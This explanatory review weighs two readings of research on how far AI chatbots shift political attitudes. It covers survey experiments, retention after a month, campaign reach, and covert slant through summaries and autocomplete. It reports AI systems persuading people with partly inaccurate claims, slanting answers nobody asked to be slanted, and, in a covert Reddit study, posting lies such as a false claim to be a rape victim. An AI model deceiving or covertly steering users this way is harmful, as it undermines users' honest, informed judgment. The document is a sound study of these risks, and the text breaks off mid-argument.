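# Does AI persuasion add up? Minimal-effects and cumulative-influence readings of the evidence

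## What the two readings say, and what a one-conversation experiment measures

AI persuasion is the change that an AI system's messages or conversations cause in what people think or want. The systems are mostly large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The best-known evidence comes from survey experiments about politics, in which a person states an opinion, talks for a few minutes with a chatbot that argues for one side, and then states their opinion again.

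Researchers disagree about what such results imply for ordinary life. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) studied conversations that lasted nine minutes on average and dealt with one issue each. Someone who opens an AI assistant three times a day has over a thousand conversations with it in a year, on all sorts of subjects, and may keep the habit for decades. On the minimal-effects reading, the evidence so far is good enough to conclude that AI has little influence on what people think and want. On the cumulative-influence reading, a study of one conversation cannot support that conclusion, because small shifts may build up over long use.

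An exposure is one occasion on which a person meets a message, or has a conversation, that could change an attitude. A single-exposure experiment is a randomised study in which each participant gets one message or conversation and then answers a survey. An attitude is an evaluation of something, such as approval of a higher minimum wage. A preference ranks options and guides choice, as when a voter leans towards one candidate over another. A voter may come to think better of a candidate and still prefer the rival, so a change in attitude does not always change a preference.

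In most of these surveys, people answer on a scale from 0 to 100, and a point is one unit on that scale. The average can rise by ten points whether or not anyone changes sides. If everyone moves from 30 to 40, nobody crosses the middle, but if everyone moves from 45 to 55, they all do. Hackenburg and colleagues label scale points "percentage points", which makes it easy to misread a ten-point shift as ten people in a hundred changing sides.

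The standard deviation (SD) is the typical spread of answers in a group, and researchers use it to compare effects across scales. If answers on a 0 to 100 scale have an SD of 25, a ten-point shift is 0.4 SD. A 0.6-point shift on a seven-point scale with an SD of 1.5 is the same size. Retention is the share of an immediate effect still present at a later survey. If a ten-point effect shrinks to four points after a month, retention is 40%.

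### One experiment, step by step

Hackenburg and colleagues, a team from the UK AI Security Institute and several universities, ran three studies with UK adults recruited between December 2024 and May 2025 through Prolific, a paid survey website. The total that most accounts quote, 76,977, adds together the participants in each study. Only 42,357 different people took part, so many did so more than once. The researchers drew an issue at random each time and did not set out to repeat one argument to the same person, so the overlap provides little evidence about repeated exposure.

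Each participant first passed a short writing test and read a consent form that mentioned a possible conversation with an AI model. They then received one political issue, rated three statements about it from 0 to 100, and explained the rating in a text box. The three studies covered 707 issues, with a balance of left-leaning and right-leaning positions.

The researchers then assigned participants to groups at random. Most talked with one of 19 language models, which was instructed to persuade them of a particular stance. Others read a fixed message of about 200 words written by a model, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. For participants who talked with a model, the researchers also randomised which of eight persuasion strategies it used (including storytelling, appeals to the person's moral values, and heavy use of facts) and whether it received information about the participant.

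Participants had to complete at least two turns of conversation to be paid, and could continue for up to ten. They averaged seven, which suggests that they did not find it a chore. They then rated the same three statements again and read a debriefing.

The effect is the average final rating in the conversation group minus that in the control group, adjusted for people's starting ratings. The control group is there because people's answers drift when they answer the same question twice. Both groups drift, so subtracting removes the drift and leaves the change caused by the conversation.

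Averaged over all conditions, a conversation moved people 9.4 points towards the stance the language model argued for. Participants who had initially disagreed with the stance moved 15.2 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues also used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations they expected to be most persuasive, given the choice of language model, training and strategy. In those conversations, the average shift was 15.9 points overall and 26.1 among initial opponents. These last two figures describe a system tuned for persuasion, and the 9.4 is the better guide to the experiment as a whole.

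Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the number of checkable claims in a conversation explains 44% of the differences in effect between conditions. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible, and each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more. Knowledge of the individual added less than half a point. Larger models did better, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them, though two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in later training differed by more than that. The researchers rated 19% of the claims as more inaccurate than accurate, and the settings that raised persuasion tended to lower accuracy.

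A fixed message from GPT-4o moved readers 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved people 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, the message moved readers 6.9 points and the conversation moved people 3.6 points more. Hackenburg and colleagues report these gains as 41% and 52%. The second percentage matches the point figures, but the first doesn't quite, since 2.9 is nearer 48% of 6.1. With both models, a page of text achieved a large part of the conversation's effect.

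### A month later

In the first of the three studies, the researchers asked participants the same questions again after one month. Everyone in the comparison had talked with GPT-4o, read the fixed message it wrote, or been in the control group. The study had two rounds of conversation, one on ten selected issues and one on a much broader set.

| What participants met | Shift straight afterwards (points) | Shift a month later (points) | Retention |
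|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation, ten issues | 8.8 | 3.2 | 36% |
| Conversation, broad set of issues | 9.0 | 3.8 | 42% |
| 200-word message, ten issues | 6.1 | 3.0 | about 50% |

Press reports put the British figure higher. In an AFP story carried by the Nigerian newspaper Vanguard, David Rand of Cornell University, a senior author of the study, said that around half of the effect remained after a month. The published paper gives 36% to 42%, as did the preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, so that is the range to use. Half is at the upper edge of what the data allow, since the 95% confidence intervals for the one-month effects run from 2.1 to 4.2 points in one round and from 2.9 to 4.6 in the other. Half also fits the fixed message, though nothing in the AFP story suggests that Rand had that message in mind.

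In the last row of the table, conversation led the fixed message by nearly three points straight after the experiment, but by only about 0.2 a month later. The estimates are imprecise enough that a lead of about a point could have remained undetected, but the shrinkage is statistically significant. So the part of the effect that fades appears to be the extra persuasion from conversation, which is the main reason for thinking that chatbots differ from leaflets. This result comes from one model and ten issues, so it may not hold for others.

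Two measurements also can't show whether an effect has stopped fading. An effect of 9 points on the first day and 3 after a month may have settled at 3 or may still be falling toward zero. The difference matters for someone who has another conversation the following week, because it determines how much of the first effect is left to add to.

### The election experiments

Candidates differ from policy statements because most voters already have a firm view of the people on the ballot. Lin and colleagues tested persuasion about candidates in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, which Nature published at the same time as the Science paper. The design was similar. Participants placed themselves between two candidates on a 0 to 100 scale, talked with a chatbot that promoted one of them, and placed themselves again, so the experiment measured preference. Vargiu and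 Nai (2025) write in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that the conversation in the American experiment had three rounds of messages, and that the model had instructions to remain respectful and factual while fitting its case to what the participant had said.

More than 2,300 Americans took part, about two months before the 2024 presidential election. Vargiu and Nai put the average shift at 2 to 3 points. In Cornell University's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, Waldron (2026) reports that the chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points and the one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters by 1.51. But Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads* quotes the co-author Gabriela Czarnek as giving a figure of 2.3 for the pro-Trump chatbot. Neither account explains the difference, but with either figure the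 shifts are in the low single digits.

The shifts were larger elsewhere. The team ran the experiment with 1,530 Canadians in the week before the April 2025 federal election, and with 2,118 Poles in the two weeks before the May 2025 presidential election. In both countries, voters who had favoured the other side moved by about 10 points. When the researchers stopped the model from citing facts, the effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that a smaller test in Massachusetts, with 500 people and a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, produced the largest shift.

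It is uncertain why chatbots moved people so much less on the American candidates. One plausible explanation is that by the autumn of 2024 American voters had already heard most of the available information about Trump and Harris, so a chatbot that persuades by supplying information had little to add. Scientific American also reports that less politically informed participants moved most, which fits this explanation. But the countries differed in many other ways, and the experiments do not isolate the effect of this difference.

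Rand told AFP that in these studies roughly one respondent in ten in Canada and Poland, and about one in 25 in the United States, named a different choice after the conversation when asked how they would vote that day. He added that voting intentions are not votes. The match between a 10-point shift and a tenth of respondents switching is a coincidence that depends on how many people stood near the middle, and one should not expect it to recur.

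Vargiu and Nai, like Rand, report that about a third of the American effect remained after a month, which is at most one point of the original 2 to 3. Neither source gives a corresponding figure for Canada or Poland, where the immediate effects were three times as large and the figure would be most informative.

### The two readings

With the numbers in view it is possible to say more exactly what divides the two sides.

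The minimal-effects reading is that the evidence shows AI has little influence on people's attitudes and preferences in ordinary life. Because this claim is only about ordinary life, someone who holds it can accept every figure given above. They can agree that a nine-minute conversation moves a paid participant by nine points, and still maintain that few people will ever have such a conversation unprompted, that most of the effect fades within weeks, and that rival messages will cancel much of what is left.

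The cumulative-influence reading holds that small effects per exposure could build up to a large one under long, frequent, personalised use. It is a claim about what may happen and what existing studies can rule out, not a claim that a large effect has already occurred. For effects to build up this way, some of each exposure's effect must last until the next, the exposures must push in roughly the same direction, and the total effect must not level off early as exposures multiply (saturation). A single-exposure experiment can provide evidence on the first condition, by measuring retention, but not on the other two.

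Defenders of the two readings can accept all the same results so far and still differ in how they extrapolate from them. The minimal-effects reading is a positive claim about the world, and its defenders go wrong if they treat the lack of long studies as if a long study had found no effect. Defenders of the cumulative-influence reading can dismiss any disappointing trial as too short unless they specify how much use, over how long, should produce a visible effect.

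### Three claims inside "small effects"

Much of the argument is confused because "small effects" can refer to three separate claims: that a single conversation with an AI doesn't change people's views much, that the change doesn't last, and that people rarely encounter AI persuasion in ordinary life. Any of these could be true while the others are false, and the evidence is better for some than for others.

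It used to be natural to believe that political persuasion of any kind has only a small effect per exposure. Vargiu and Nai give a realistic estimate for political advertising of less than one percentage point of vote choice. A shift of 9 or 10 points looks like an effect of a different order. Even the American shift, which Rand called "not a huge effect" in Scientific American, was roughly four times larger than that of traditional advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020, according to Waldron.

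The advertising estimate is in percentage points of votes, while the chatbot results are mostly in points on a scale, so it would be a mistake to compare 10 with 1 and call it a tenfold difference. Rand's figure of one American respondent in 25 who switched is more comparable, but it still reflects intentions stated minutes after a conversation, whereas the advertising estimates are of actual choices. The setting probably inflates the results as well. A plain 200-word message moved British participants by 6 points, which no one would expect of a leaflet through the door. This suggests that attentive, paid readers and loosely held opinions explain much of the effect. Nature Asia (2025) also notes that participants in the election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them. That may have put some on their guard, and it may have led others to give the answers they thought the researchers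 expected (a demand effect).

Even after a generous discount for all this, it is hard to argue that an assigned conversation has a small effect by the standards of political persuasion. The effect is large for policy issues and modest for famous candidates in a saturated campaign, though still larger than that of advertisements.

The minimal-effects reading is better supported, though not fully, in its claim that the effects are short-lived. Between 58% and 64% of the British effect had gone within a month, and about two-thirds of the American one. But Rand pointed out to AFP that social scientists comparatively rarely find effects that last a month at all, and the 3 to 4 points that remained in Britain came from a single conversation, with no reminder. On this evidence, the effects mostly fade but do not vanish, and whether the remainder matters depends on what happens when another exposure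 follows before it has gone.

The experiments give the least information about the claim that people rarely meet AI persuasion in ordinary life, because the researchers supplied the conversation. They chose the topic, the stance and the persuader, and they paid people to take part. Hackenburg and colleagues call whether people will sustain demanding political discussions with AI outside a survey a critical bottleneck. The UK AI Security Institute repeats this doubt in its summary, *How do AI models persuade?*, and adds that there is little evidence so far of anyone using such systems for malicious persuasion at scale. Rand likewise says in Waldron's article that a chatbot can only persuade people who engage with it.

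Suppose that one adult in twenty has a conversation like the ones in the British experiment during a campaign. If it shifts their views by 9.4 points on average, the average shift across the whole population is 9.4 divided by 20, or a little under half a point. If 40% of the effect remains a month later, the population average falls to about 0.2 points. The result is this small because few people have the conversation and most of its effect fades, even though the initial effect on those who have it isn't weak.

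The minimal-effects reading therefore now rests more on the claims that AI persuasion fades quickly and that people rarely encounter it than on the claim that each exposure has a small effect. Its defenders have a stronger case when they cite fading effects and people's lack of interest than when they cite the weakness of political advertising, which supports the small-effect claim, the one under the most pressure.

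It also shows where that case is open to attack. The British and American experiments tested overt persuasion, in which people were assigned a conversation that openly argued a position. It may well be that few people will seek out such conversations, but many already talk to AI systems about other things. Vargiu and Nai mention holiday plans, everyday tasks and requests for advice on matters "ranging from the trivial to the existential". If those conversations carried an unnoticed slant, which is stealth persuasion, people could be exposed to it every day, whether or not they wanted a political debate. None of the experiments described so far measured how strong the effect of such exposure would be. It might be far weaker than the effect of an open argument packed with evidence, because so much of the measured effect seems to come from the evidence.

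## The case that AI influence is weak

Most people who hold the minimal-effects reading accept that a chatbot can change minds in an experiment. Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, calls this the "easy" part. Simon (2026) writes in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that getting someone's attention is difficult, and that shifting an opinion they already hold is harder still. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, concludes that persuasion in studies does not translate into persuasion in the world. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, is less certain. Linch's best guess is that AI systems persuade somewhat better than the median person and somewhat worse than the median professional. This estimate is lower than the experiments suggest because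 Linch gives more weight to an overall impression of the real world than to a limited set of trials.

The argument that AI influence is weak has five premises. First, a person has to receive a message before they can accept it. Second, few people will sit through a political argument with a chatbot. Third, those who do already have opinions and also hear from other sides. Fourth, any change in their opinions mostly fades. Fifth, nobody has seen a large effect outside the laboratory. The first two premises have the most support, and the last is weaker than it looks.

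These writers accept much of the laboratory evidence that AI can persuade. Tadepalli and Linch both describe newer experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues released in June 2026. Across nearly 20,000 conversations, AI systems moved people about 5 points more than champion debaters and professional canvassers. The debaters matched the AI only when the researchers coached them and limited the AI to messages as short as theirs. In a separate test, the AI was nearly three times as effective as canvassers at raising money for charity, though Linch points out that the donations were fractions of a pound.

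### Receiving and accepting

In 1992 the political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps. A voter first receives a message, and then accepts or rejects it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) applies this division to chatbots. The average effect on a population is the share of people who receive the message multiplied by the average effect on those who do. In an experiment that pays people to talk to a chatbot, nearly everyone receives the message, so the experiment measures only the average effect on people who receive it.

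Chen and colleagues tried to measure both. For their first experiment, in December 2024, they recruited 5,198 people through Prolific. The issue was whether undocumented immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. One group watched an unrelated video, and a second watched a teacher explain for three minutes why he supports the policy. The others exchanged messages with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic. The model identified itself as an AI to some of them and as a person to others. The conversations were short, with a median of about 100 words from the participant and 258 from the model.

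The chatbot moved people 0.36 points on a five-point scale, and the teacher's video moved them 0.35. Five weeks later the effects were 0.21 and 0.20. There was no detectable difference between the two at either time, and people responded the same way whether or not the chatbot claimed to be human.

A three-minute video is longer than most campaign advertisements, so the second experiment (5,267 people) used real ones of 30 to 60 seconds. It covered tuition for immigrants, restroom access for transgender people and a $15 minimum wage, with the chatbot and the advertisement arguing against the wage increase. The chatbot ran on a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and still had no advantage. On the five-point scale the advertisements did slightly better, by 0.06. (The paper gives a total of 10,417 participants, slightly fewer than the two sample sizes add up to.)

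Chen and colleagues then estimated what each method would cost a campaign. Unlike ordinary viewers, survey participants watch a video to the end because the researchers tell them to pay attention. The team therefore asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the measured effect would remain if the video were a YouTube advertisement that viewers cannot skip. The median answer was 14%, and answers ranged from 1% to 60%. Chen and colleagues used 1%, citing the very small effects that field experiments on campaigning often find. In the first experiment, support for the tuition policy was still about 5 percentage points higher at the follow-up. One per cent of that is 0.05 percentage points, or one person persuaded for every 2,000 views. At $50 per thousand views, a campaign would pay $100 for each person persuaded.

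The researchers tested recruitment for the chatbot directly. They spent $199.74 on Meta ads inviting people to chat, and got 55 conversations in which the person wrote at least one message. A second campaign offered people $1 to take part and got 102 such conversations. The researchers assumed that these conversations would be as persuasive as the ones in the survey, and so would persuade one in twenty people.

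| Method | Price | Assumed long-term effect (percentage points) | Cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $50 per 1,000 views | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, unpaid participants from Meta | $3.68 per conversation | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, participants from Meta paid $1 | $2.64 per conversation | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, participants from Prolific | $2.39 per conversation | 5 | $48 |

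The calculation behind this table discounts the advertisement by 99% and the chatbot not at all, a limitation that Chen and colleagues acknowledge, so the table doesn't show that chatbots are cheaper. With the median expert's figure of 14%, the advertisement would cost about $7 per person persuaded. If the 14% also applied to the chatbot, its cost would rise to between about $340 and $530. A conversation probably deserves a smaller discount, since someone who types a reply is giving at least some attention, but the comparison depends almost entirely on a discount that nobody has measured. The calculation also counts people as "persuaded voters" if they come to agree with a policy statement, which doesn't mean they changed their vote.

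Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement offering payment, 73 (less than 1%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Chen and colleagues calculate that showing the advertisement to 130 million people, about half of American adults, would produce 1.1 million conversations and persuade 57,000 people. Even this estimate assumes that conversations work as well outside the survey as in it.

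### Newer models against advertisements

The finding that chatbots only match advertisements held for less than a year. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two further experiments with 19,145 participants in total and seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

In the first, in August 2025, chatbots raised support for the immigration policy by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign advertisement. On the minimum wage, the figures were 13.6 and 5.9. This second comparison is less reliable because a technical fault replaced the advertisement with a blank page. The 5.9 figure is instead an estimate from the researchers' earlier study, adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants.

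The second experiment, in November 2025, had no advertisement. Each chatbot argued against the participant's view, and the effects ranged from 11.8 percentage points for Grok 4 to 18.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

It is less clear why the newer chatbots did better. Chen and colleagues attribute it to general gains in capability, but the newer models also had different instructions and wrote much more. Their median was 614 words per conversation in August and 757 in November, compared with fewer than 300 in the earlier study. Length seems to matter, because debaters matched the AI once it had to write shorter messages, although coaching also helped them.

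The new study also complicates the idea that AI persuades people by giving them facts. Chen and colleagues reused the instruction that had worked best for Hackenburg's team, which told the model to rely on information. On average, it made no difference. It made the Claude and Grok models more persuasive, but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 percentage points to 11.0.

This weakens the minimal-effects reading at the accepting step. Its defenders can no longer say that a conversation with a chatbot is about as persuasive as an advertisement, at least straight afterwards. The new experiments had no later survey, so the lead over advertisements may not last. The receiving step is unchanged. If chatbots now persuade one and a half times as many of the people they talk to, the imagined Meta campaign, which shows an advertisement to half the adults in the country, would persuade about 86,000 people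 instead of 57,000.

### How many people reply

Campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections used chatbots to text voters, which tested the chatbots' reach on a larger scale. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, the Democratic firm Vector Political sent over 3 million texts, which led to over 35,000 conversations, or about 1.2%. The congressional candidate Ace Parsi sent 23,000 texts, which led to conversations with about 400 people, or 1.7%.

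A partner at Vector also told CBS News that 10% to 20% of those who reply stay in the conversation for at least an hour. Tadepalli attributes that figure to the campaign with the 1.7% reply rate, but the two figures come from different organisations. If the 10% to 20% range holds for all of Vector's conversations, 3 million texts led to between 3,500 and 7,000 exchanges of an hour or more. An hour of texting can include long gaps, so these were not necessarily longer arguments than the ones in the experiments.

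The Meta advertisement, Vector and Parsi each got 1% to 2% of people, or slightly fewer, to talk. If Vector's conversations worked as well as the British ones, everyone who received a text would shift by an average of about 0.1 points that day.

That estimate could be wrong in either direction. Vector sells the service, so it has an interest in impressive numbers, and people who answer a campaign's text may already lean towards the candidate. Neither organisation reported whether anyone changed their mind. A campaign can have more conversations by sending more texts, but a low reply rate still limits the share of voters it can move. A few thousand persuaded people could be enough to decide a very close race, but they make little difference to the opinions of a whole population.

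### Opinions people already hold

The premise about existing opinions predates chatbots. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are not gullible. They compare what they hear with what they already believe, consider whether they can trust the source, and reject a good deal of what fails these checks. Propaganda and advertising therefore tend to achieve less than people assume. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) give the difficulty of mass persuasion as one reason to think that AI had little influence on the 2024 elections. They argue that politicians' willingness to lie mattered much more.

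The experiments support this only in part. People who started out opposed moved further than average in the British study, and chatbots shifted people against their stated views on both issues in November 2025. Tadepalli replies that anyone willing to join such a study probably doesn't hold their beliefs very strongly. This is plausible and fits the small shifts among Americans on Trump and Harris, but it is a guess about who volunteers. Outside surveys, too, most people have given little thought to most policies.

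Mercier's argument also doesn't imply that chatbots will fail to persuade people. Someone who weighs evidence sensibly should shift their view when a chatbot presents a lot of it, and weighing evidence protects people poorly when they can't tell which claims are false.

None of the experiments described so far let a rival answer the chatbot, so they do not show how much opposing messages would cancel out. There is better evidence that the effects fade. In the first Chen experiment, the rise in support for the tuition policy shrank from about 13 percentage points to about 5 in five weeks, so the share that remained was close to that found in Britain. On the full five-point index, an average of three questions, 57% of the effect remained, so the rate of fading depends somewhat on the measure.

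### No visible effect in the world

Tadepalli's main argument is that if campaigns and intelligence agencies had a superhuman tool for persuasion, its effects should be visible by now. He finds none in the midterms or in foreign propaganda.

Many advertisements in the 2026 midterms used AI. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) counted 164 advertisements made or enhanced with AI by early September, with just under $80 million spent on them. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* put the count at close to 300 by the last weekend before the vote on 3 November, and the spending at over $187 million, compared with about $50,000 spent in 2024. These are minimum figures, because the researchers find the advertisements through news reports, disclaimers and their own viewing. NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but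 they're probably not going anywhere* reports that more than 90% of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost.

However, these advertisements have little to do with chatbots. Salon's *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (2026), by researchers at the Wesleyan project, describes a range from realistic fake footage of politicians to slight visual improvements that viewers might not notice. All of them use AI to make video with a fixed message for a mass audience. If they fail to persuade, that is weak evidence about a chatbot that responds to what a person types.

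More generally, an election has no control group, so no one can observe how the same races would have gone without the advertisements. If a candidate lost by five percentage points, the advertisements may have reduced the margin from six, done nothing, or put voters off, and the result alone is not enough to tell which. Candidates who are already behind may also be quicker to try something new, which would make an effective technique look like a losing one.

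The claim that the advertisements "didn't sway voters" rests on strategists' opinions. One strategist, the Democrat Basil Smikle, told NHPR that the advertisements weren't "necessarily pivotal", which is weaker than saying they had no effect.

Tadepalli offers a better test. If AI messages were changing minds, he argues, the side sending most of them should have gained late in the campaign and done better than its polls predicted. Instead the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. But the campaigns were using AI advertisements for months, so autumn polls would already have included most of their effect. Polls are also wrong for other reasons, such as misjudging who will vote. A four-point polling error could easily hide an effect as small as that of ordinary political advertising.

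The midterms count against the more dramatic predictions. If AI advertisements had moved everyone who saw them by ten percentage points, it would be hard to explain why the party that bought nearly all of them did so badly. But the results are too coarse to distinguish an effect of one percentage point from none, or to reveal slower changes. Simon himself, in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, expects the damage from AI to come through a gradual loss of trust in institutions.

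Foreign propaganda has a similar record. Tadepalli writes that none of the five operations in OpenAI's first report on covert uses of ChatGPT scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such efforts spread, and that some had the model write replies to their own posts. CNA reports that three groups of China-linked accounts active before the midterms got most of their attention from within their own circles. Because these operations failed to get much outside attention, they don't show what happens when people do listen. The evidence is also selective, since the public only learns about operations that somebody caught.

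Linch describes one counterexample, in which an artificial test seems to have understated how persuasive AI is. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran accounts written by GPT-4o on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to argue with them. The accounts were better at changing minds than about 98% of users. When OpenAI had contractors rate arguments of the same kind, the model beat only about 78%. The two measures differ too much for an exact comparison, and the accounts also posted lies, including one account's claim to be a rape victim. People had come to the forum looking for an argument, so the case is consistent with the view that attention is the main obstacle.

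### Assistants that already have people's attention

All this evidence on reach concerns persuaders who start without an audience. A campaign has to text 3 million people to get 35,000 conversations, but the company that runs a popular assistant already has its users' attention. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that six leading chatbots had 121 million daily users in March 2025. Reach may not be the limiting factor for whoever controls or can influence what these systems say.

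Skeptics usually reply that people rarely bring up politics with an assistant and can stop whenever they like. Someone who asks for help with a spreadsheet doesn't receive a political message, and would probably find one irritating.

But "rarely" could still cover a lot of people in an election year. *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections?* (The Standard, 2026) reports a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation. One in five voters planned to use AI to look into a race on their ballot, and about two in five had already received election information in an AI search summary. That second share is more than thirty times Vector's reply rate. Reading a summary is a much weaker exposure than a nine-minute argument, and only 1% of respondents considered AI their most credible source. Even so, political groups track AI models' answers about candidates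 and look for ways to change them.

Chen and colleagues accept part of the objection. They tested one conversation per person and think chatbots will very likely become more persuasive as users come to trust them.

The other half of the reply, that users can walk away, assumes they notice an attempt to persuade them. Simon defines persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and treats manipulation as separate. Tadepalli sets aside the case of an AI that controls a platform and slants its recommendations. These limits are sensible for discussing what the experiments imply about campaigns, but they leave out stealth persuasion, and much of the evidence on reach does not apply to a slant in the answers people already ask for.

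## The case that daily use could add up to a large influence

People use AI assistants every day for their own reasons, and if the answers are slanted, users take in the slant along with the recipe or summary they wanted. Users also seem to trust assistants, many of which remember earlier conversations. Since millions of people use the same model, a slant in one conversation will probably recur in others. On the cumulative-influence reading, these conditions could make small effects from each exposure add up to a large one over years.

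Researchers who have run experiments on AI persuasion present a large cumulative influence as a possibility. Daniel Karell, a sociologist at Yale who has tested how AI summaries of history affect opinions, says in AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias* that the effects are "modest but could compound" in someone who often asks chatbots for facts. Mor Naaman, an information scientist at Cornell, sounds more worried. In Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, he says that flipping an election would take only "20,000 people in Pennsylvania". *Artificial Intelligence Is Stereotypically Linked More with Socially Dominant Groups*, a study of stereotypes in language, makes the more general argument that a small but systematic bias matters because billions of daily interactions spread it. Karell and Naaman are both extrapolating from experiments in which people encountered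 the AI in a single sitting.

The premise about daily use is fairly safe. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy cites polls in which between 8% and 40% of US adults have used AI for election information, depending on how the pollster asks. It also cites a finding that 65% of Americans at least sometimes see AI summaries in search results. Trust is harder to establish. In the political consultants' survey before the midterms, only 1% of voters called AI their most credible source. But the cumulative-influence reading requires only that people accept the particular answers AI gives them, which they can do even if they distrust AI in general.

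### Influence that nobody asked for

Karell's experiment resembles an ordinary request for information. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read summaries of the Seattle General Strike of 1919, in which 65,000 workers stopped work, and of a 1968 campaign by student groups that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments.

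One group read Wikipedia's account. Another read summaries by GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to act as a historian and teacher, with no instruction to favour a side. For two other groups, the researchers told the model to frame the events in a liberal or a conservative way. All the AI summaries kept to the facts. Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

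| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Difference in SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | | |
| GPT-4o, no slant requested | 3.57 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

A five-point scale has four steps, so a difference of 0.10 corresponds to 2.5 points on a 0 to 100 scale. That is about a quarter as far as British participants moved after a nine-minute argument, even though nobody here was trying to persuade anyone.

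The result is fragile, though, because Shu and colleagues found no clear effect of the default summaries when they looked at liberals, moderates and conservatives separately. Effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, but a further analysis found moderate evidence of no effect in each one. It is hard to see how an effect could exist overall but in none of the groups, which is a reason to wait for a replication before relying on the result. Wikipedia may also have its own slant, and the experiment measures only the difference between the two sources, so it can't show which is closer to neutral.

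The second study found a much larger effect, using a tool that the researchers had deliberately slanted. Sterling Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues published it in *Science Advances* in March 2026, and *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the design. In the first of two experiments, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in schools. Some wrote unaided. Others used a writing tool in which GPT-3.5 suggested phrases of about 24 words, always in favour of testing, which they could accept by pressing tab. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments and then wrote without the tool. Everyone then answered a survey that mixed the question of interest with unrelated ones to make the purpose harder to guess.

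People who used the slanted tool ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote unaided. The list of arguments had a weaker effect, so writing alongside the suggestions seems to have an influence of its own. The team can't say why. People may adjust their opinion to match what they have written, infer their opinion from it, or recall the tool's arguments most easily.

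About 30% of those who used the tool accepted none of its words, and their views shifted too. This is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because people who reject every suggestion are not a random sample and may already have differed from the control group.

In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had recorded participants' opinions weeks earlier, so they could measure how each person's views changed. The views of those who received suggestions again moved in the direction of the tool's bias, while the control group's did not. The team warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and others straight afterwards. Neither warning reduced the shift, as Naaman says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. According to Science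 News, roughly three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced.

Half a point on this scale is about 12 points out of 100, more than the 9.4 points from an open argument in the British study. The comparison is loose because the issues and participants differed, but it casts doubt on the assumption that stealth persuasion must be weaker than overt persuasion. Telling users about the bias also failed to protect them, which further weakens the reply that they can walk away from a biased assistant.

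The study is weaker evidence about the assistants that people use now. The researchers had programmed every suggestion to push the same way, and participants were writing about the issue on which the tool was biased. Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, reports that in an earlier experiment by the same group, which had a similar design, people with a slanted assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it about social media. Both results describe what a company could do with a writing tool if it chose to, or what might happen if a strong slant got in by accident. Dolan adds that the 2026 study measured only short-term effects, and that nobody knows whether they last or whether repetition would compound them.

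There is also some evidence that chatbots affect preferences. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that people were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the original. The summaries framed products more positively than the reviewers had, although nobody had asked the chatbot to sell anything.

### Why a shared lean does not cancel

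People have always taken opinions from sources that get things wrong. A teacher may exaggerate in one direction and an uncle in the other, and across a country many of these errors offset each other. But when millions of people use the same assistant, its errors may all push them in the same direction.

Suppose each person in a group asks one question, and the answer moves their opinion one point up or down. If the direction is random, like a coin toss, the average shift is typically about one point divided by the square root of the number of people, so it gets closer to zero as the group grows. If the answers instead lean slightly one way, with 55% pushing up and 45% pushing down, the expected average shift is 0.55 minus 0.45, or 0.1 points upward, regardless of the group's size.

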